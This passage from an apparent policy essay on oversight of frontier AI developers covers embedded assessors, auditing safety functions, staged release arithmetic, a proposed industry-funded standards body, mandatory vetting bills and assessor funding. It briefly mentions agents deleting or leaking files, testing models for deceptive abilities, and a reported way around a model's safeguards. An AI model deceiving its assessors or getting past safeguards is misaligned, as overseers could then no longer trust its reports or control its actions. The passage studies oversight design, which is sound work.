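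Moving examiners between banks every few years also helps, but they take their knowledge of each bank with them. If an assessor left Anthropic after two years, their replacement would have to learn how its training works from the beginning. Knowledge of a particular frontier AI system is so hard to acquire that frequent rotation would remove much of the benefit of embedding assessors.

Having examiners on site doesn't guarantee that they will know what a company is doing, either. Dozens of federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when one of its offices lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had not told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) about the size and nature of the trades. The OCC had also failed to follow up routine reports showing that the office was repeatedly breaching its risk limits.

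### Approving the safety function instead of the product

Auditing how a company decides to release a robotaxi eases the shortage of expertise, because an outsider who cannot judge the software may still be able to judge the decision process. EU and UN rules for automated vehicles already require manufacturers to run a safety management system. An auditor of such a system asks who can refuse a release, what evidence those people see and what happens to their objections.

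The audit's result can also remain useful for several versions. In its pilot with four developers, METR examined a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, rather than the weeks before a particular release.

An auditor can approve a company just because its paperwork is good, as happened at PIP. An auditor of an AI developer therefore has to test the safety function as well as read its documentation.

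One way to test reviewers is to plant known faults in candidate versions without telling them. If the reviewers catch all 29 of 29 planted faults, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least nine in ten faults of that kind. But reviewers lose nothing by rejecting a version that nobody meant to release, so the test measures how well they notice problems and gives little evidence of whether they would refuse a launch the chief executive wants.

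Past release decisions are better evidence of whether management heeds safety objections. Suppose management overruled a safety objection in one release out of five. An auditor who picked ten past releases at random would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one such case, provided the reviewers had put their objections in writing.

Bank supervisors have long used this approach. Banks use mathematical models to decide whom to lend to and estimate how much they could lose, and supervisors cannot rebuild thousands of them. So in 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to have each model validated by people independent of its developers and users. The validators were to check that the model's theory made sense, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. The guidance called for "effective challenge", which depends on the reviewers' incentives,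 competence and influence within the bank. Reviewers who lack any one of these are unlikely to stop a bad model.

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show how separate validation can fail. That January, the office that incurred the losses adopted a new model of its own risk, which roughly halved the reported figure. One of the model's spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, so it understated price volatility by about half. The bank's separate validation group had approved the model. The bank's investigation later found that the validators had felt pressure to finish quickly and had not tested the model enough against past results.

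A supervisor who checked only that JPMorgan had independent validators would have missed the error, but rebuilding a few of the calculations might have exposed it. Supervisors who approve an internal function therefore need enough technical staff to repeat some of its work, though far fewer than they would need to do all of it.

### Releasing in stages

Staged approval deals with the limits of testing. A drug company tries a new drug on a small group of people, then on larger groups, and the regulator keeps collecting reports after the drug goes on sale. London and Danks propose the same for self-driving cars, because in both cases nobody knows in advance all the conditions that affect whether the product works.

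Their first phase uses simulation and closed tracks to find out where the car begins to fail. In the second, developers test the car in real traffic under close monitoring, starting in easy conditions and moving to harder ones. This phase ends when the developer believes, and the regulator agrees, that the car can operate by itself in a defined set of conditions. In the third, trained engineers at first supervise the car in ordinary use and record every intervention, while the regulator measures the car's reliability over time.

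The regulator would approve an "ensemble", meaning the hardware and software together with the conditions the developer designed them for. It could block sales until the evidence was good enough, require changes afterwards, and compel the developer to disclose all its data from design onwards, while keeping trade secrets confidential. London and Danks expect the regulator to gain expertise from seeing many companies' systems, so the design could eventually ease the shortages of information and expertise as well.

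Releasing a system in stages lets a regulator limit the expected number of failures at each stage. The AI agent that completed 10,000 test tasks without deleting or leaking files it shouldn't have touched could still have a failure rate as high as 300 per million runs. If the regulator caps the first stage at 10,000 runs, the expected number of failures in that stage is at most about three, at 95 per cent confidence. If that stage has no failures, the total of clean runs doubles and the upper bound on the failure rate halves, so the next stage can be twice as large with the same limit of about three expected failures.

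| Stage | Clean runs so far | Upper bound on failures per million runs | Runs allowed in this stage | Expected failures at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 300 | 10,000 | 3 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 150 | 20,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 75 | 40,000 | 3 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 38 | 80,000 | 3 |
| 5 | 160,000 | 19 | 160,000 | 3 |
| 6 | 320,000 | 9 | 320,000 | 3 |
| 7 | 640,000 | 5 | 640,000 | 3 |

After seven stages without a failure, the agent has completed 1.28 million runs, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 2.3 per million. If customers then run it a million times a day, they can expect at most two or three failures a day, compared with up to 300 if the developer had released it to everyone after the first test.

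Suppose the agent's true failure rate is one in 10,000 runs. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing the original test. If it passes and is released without stages, it will fail about 127 times in the next 1.27 million runs. If the regulator stops the rollout after any stage with a failure, the agent will fail about twice on average before it is withdrawn. The caps alone account for this reduction, because nobody has learned anything more about the agent in advance.

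The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that someone notices every failure before the next stage begins, and that early customers use the agent much as later ones will. The last assumption may not hold if trusted organisations get the agent first, because they are unlikely to try to make it misbehave. If no failures occur while hospitals and power companies use the agent, that is little evidence of what criminals could do with it.

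The most demanding assumption is that the system doesn't change. If the developer updates the agent after stage four, the 160,000 clean runs came from the old version, and a strict regulator would restart at stage one. With one week per stage, a developer that updates its agent every month would never finish all seven stages. It would have to update less often or persuade the regulator that the old evidence still applies.

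A rule that ends the rollout after a single failure would also stop many good systems. An agent that fails once in a million runs has only a 28 per cent chance of passing all seven stages. A more practical rule would slow the expansion after a failure. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7. The regulator could then let the total grow by about 60 per cent, instead of doubling it, to keep the expected failures in the next stage at three.

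Staging is also suitable only when three failures are tolerable. They are if the system deletes a folder, but not if it helps with a biological weapon. No one can stage the release of an open model, because the developer can't cap how often people run downloaded copies.

London and Danks concede that their scheme would slow some development and that regulatory capture is a risk. They also discuss the ethical problem that pedestrians near a half-tested car, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part. They reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, and that a regulator able to stop the experiment is better than none. They expect developers to resist because the costs would fall on a few companies while the benefits would be spread across the public. They argue from the analogy with drugs and from general principles, so they do not show that staging has made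 cars safer. California's permits, which have separate phases of testing, come closest to a trial of the idea.

### An industry-funded standards body

Embedding and staging are of limited use if each company negotiates its own terms. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, is funded by them, and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

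The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes Hassabis's plan for a body that would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

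A common body could hire specialists whom no single agency has and use the same methods on every model. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that inconsistent methods make assessors' results hard to compare. She added that testing only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A standards body could specify which software to use.

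Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and two colleagues raise five problems with the plan in their article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

- Companies would fund their own evaluators, much as issuers of bonds paid the agencies that rated them before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but the public members can acquire conflicts of interest too.
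- The body would hold early access to every leading model and would discover dangerous abilities, so foreign spies would want to get into it. If intelligence agencies took it over, it would lose its public role, but if they stayed away, some dangerous abilities might go unexamined.
- Allied governments may not accept standards from an American body that the industry funds. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
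- Without a guaranteed right of access, the body could examine only what companies chose to show it, and most of the people able to do the testing work for those companies.
- No settled science of assessment exists, and a certificate issued on one day may not hold for a system that changes the next.

They treat these as requirements for the design rather than reasons to delay. Their main remedy is to separate setting standards, providing testing equipment, and evaluation. Money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies would fund shared testing equipment. This would deal with much of the first problem, because a company could pay for the equipment without influencing the standard. It would do little about the last problem, which more money and better governance cannot quickly solve.

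FINRA's own record is mixed. A review it commissioned in 2009 into its staff's failure to stop Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud found that FINRA's predecessor had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Like the examiners at JPMorgan, its staff failed to use information they had.

A thirty-day review would also probably be too short for outsiders to understand how a developer trained a model, though it would be long enough to run several million automated tests and try known methods of attack. The body would do better if it already knew each developer well when the review began, as embedded assessors could.

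### Mandatory vetting

Hassabis's plan starts as voluntary. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that vetting should be mandatory from the start and that a model that fails should stay off the market. He points out that developers can abandon voluntary reviews whenever they like. He also thinks the present system is arbitrary. The government issued its June directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards, and did not explain what had changed when it later lifted the restrictions.

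Sexton considers two possible reviewers. The first is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit. It could use classified information easily, but government agencies can be slow, and a White House could block a model for reasons unrelated to safety. CAISI's budget is only $15 million a year, and Sexton wants at least $100 million.

The second is a set of private auditors licensed by the government, called independent verification organisations. They might work faster and be harder for politicians to influence. But the developers would pay them, and Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps. They would also have more trouble getting classified information.

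Two draft laws from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, take the second route. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton notes that neither draft requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. Models are released by default, so a release shows only that no verifier reported an imminent catastrophic risk.

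In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require evaluation by CAISI before a release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds this requirement weaker than it looks, because CAISI could not block a release and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore delay releases without adding much assurance. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system closer to aviation's, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

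Khan also objects that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control over an AI system or how fast AI improves itself, and no certified assessors to carry out the audits, though OpenAI's blueprint depends on both. The blueprint leaves CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would measure. The blueprint also never defines "severe risk", although several of the duties it sets out depend on the term.

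The blueprint would replace state laws such as California's SB 53 with federal rules, and the order in which Congress does this could matter a lot. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but building the methods and training the assessors would take years. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, they would be gone before the federal rules worked. It could avoid this gap by bringing the federal rules into force first and cancelling the state laws only once CAISI can do its job.

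The missing methods are a problem for every design that relies on expert judgement, including the draft laws and Hassabis's body. A mandatory review could still check things that need no new science, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised and whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Such a review would support a conclusion about the developer's conduct, but not the verdict Sexton wants on whether the model is safe to release.

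### Choosing and paying the assessor

The Gujarat experiment provides the strongest evidence for any design in this field. Factories did not choose or pay their auditors, and engineers checked the auditors' work. None of the embedded arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI has all three features.

Some assessors, such as Transluce, refuse payment from the companies they assess. This removes a financial pressure, but they still need the company's permission to return. Refusing payment also limits the work to organisations that can raise money elsewhere. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors and says that payment never depends on the result, but a company that disliked the result could still hire someone else next time.

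Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic has written that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has other reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

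When Anthropic announced the partnership, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The company aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

A pooled system might charge every frontier developer a levy and let an independent body assign the assessors. Developers should be able to afford this. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, so an equal share of a $100 million annual fund would cost each about $20 million, a tenth of what Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation. A levy proportional to revenue or computing power would be easier on small companies.

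Assigning assessors at random is more difficult. Gujarat had many audit firms that could measure the smoke from a chimney, but very few organisations can assess a frontier model, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If only four or five assessors are competent, and some have conflicts of interest, there would be few left to choose from. Sending a different team each year would also lose much of what the previous team had learned. An independent body could instead appoint an assessor for a fixed term of several years, during which the developer could not dismiss the assessor.

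Checking the assessors' work would also be harder than in Gujarat. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests, or search the same transcripts for failures that the first team missed. No official check of this kind exists for frontier AI, so a careless assessor currently has little reason to fear being caught.
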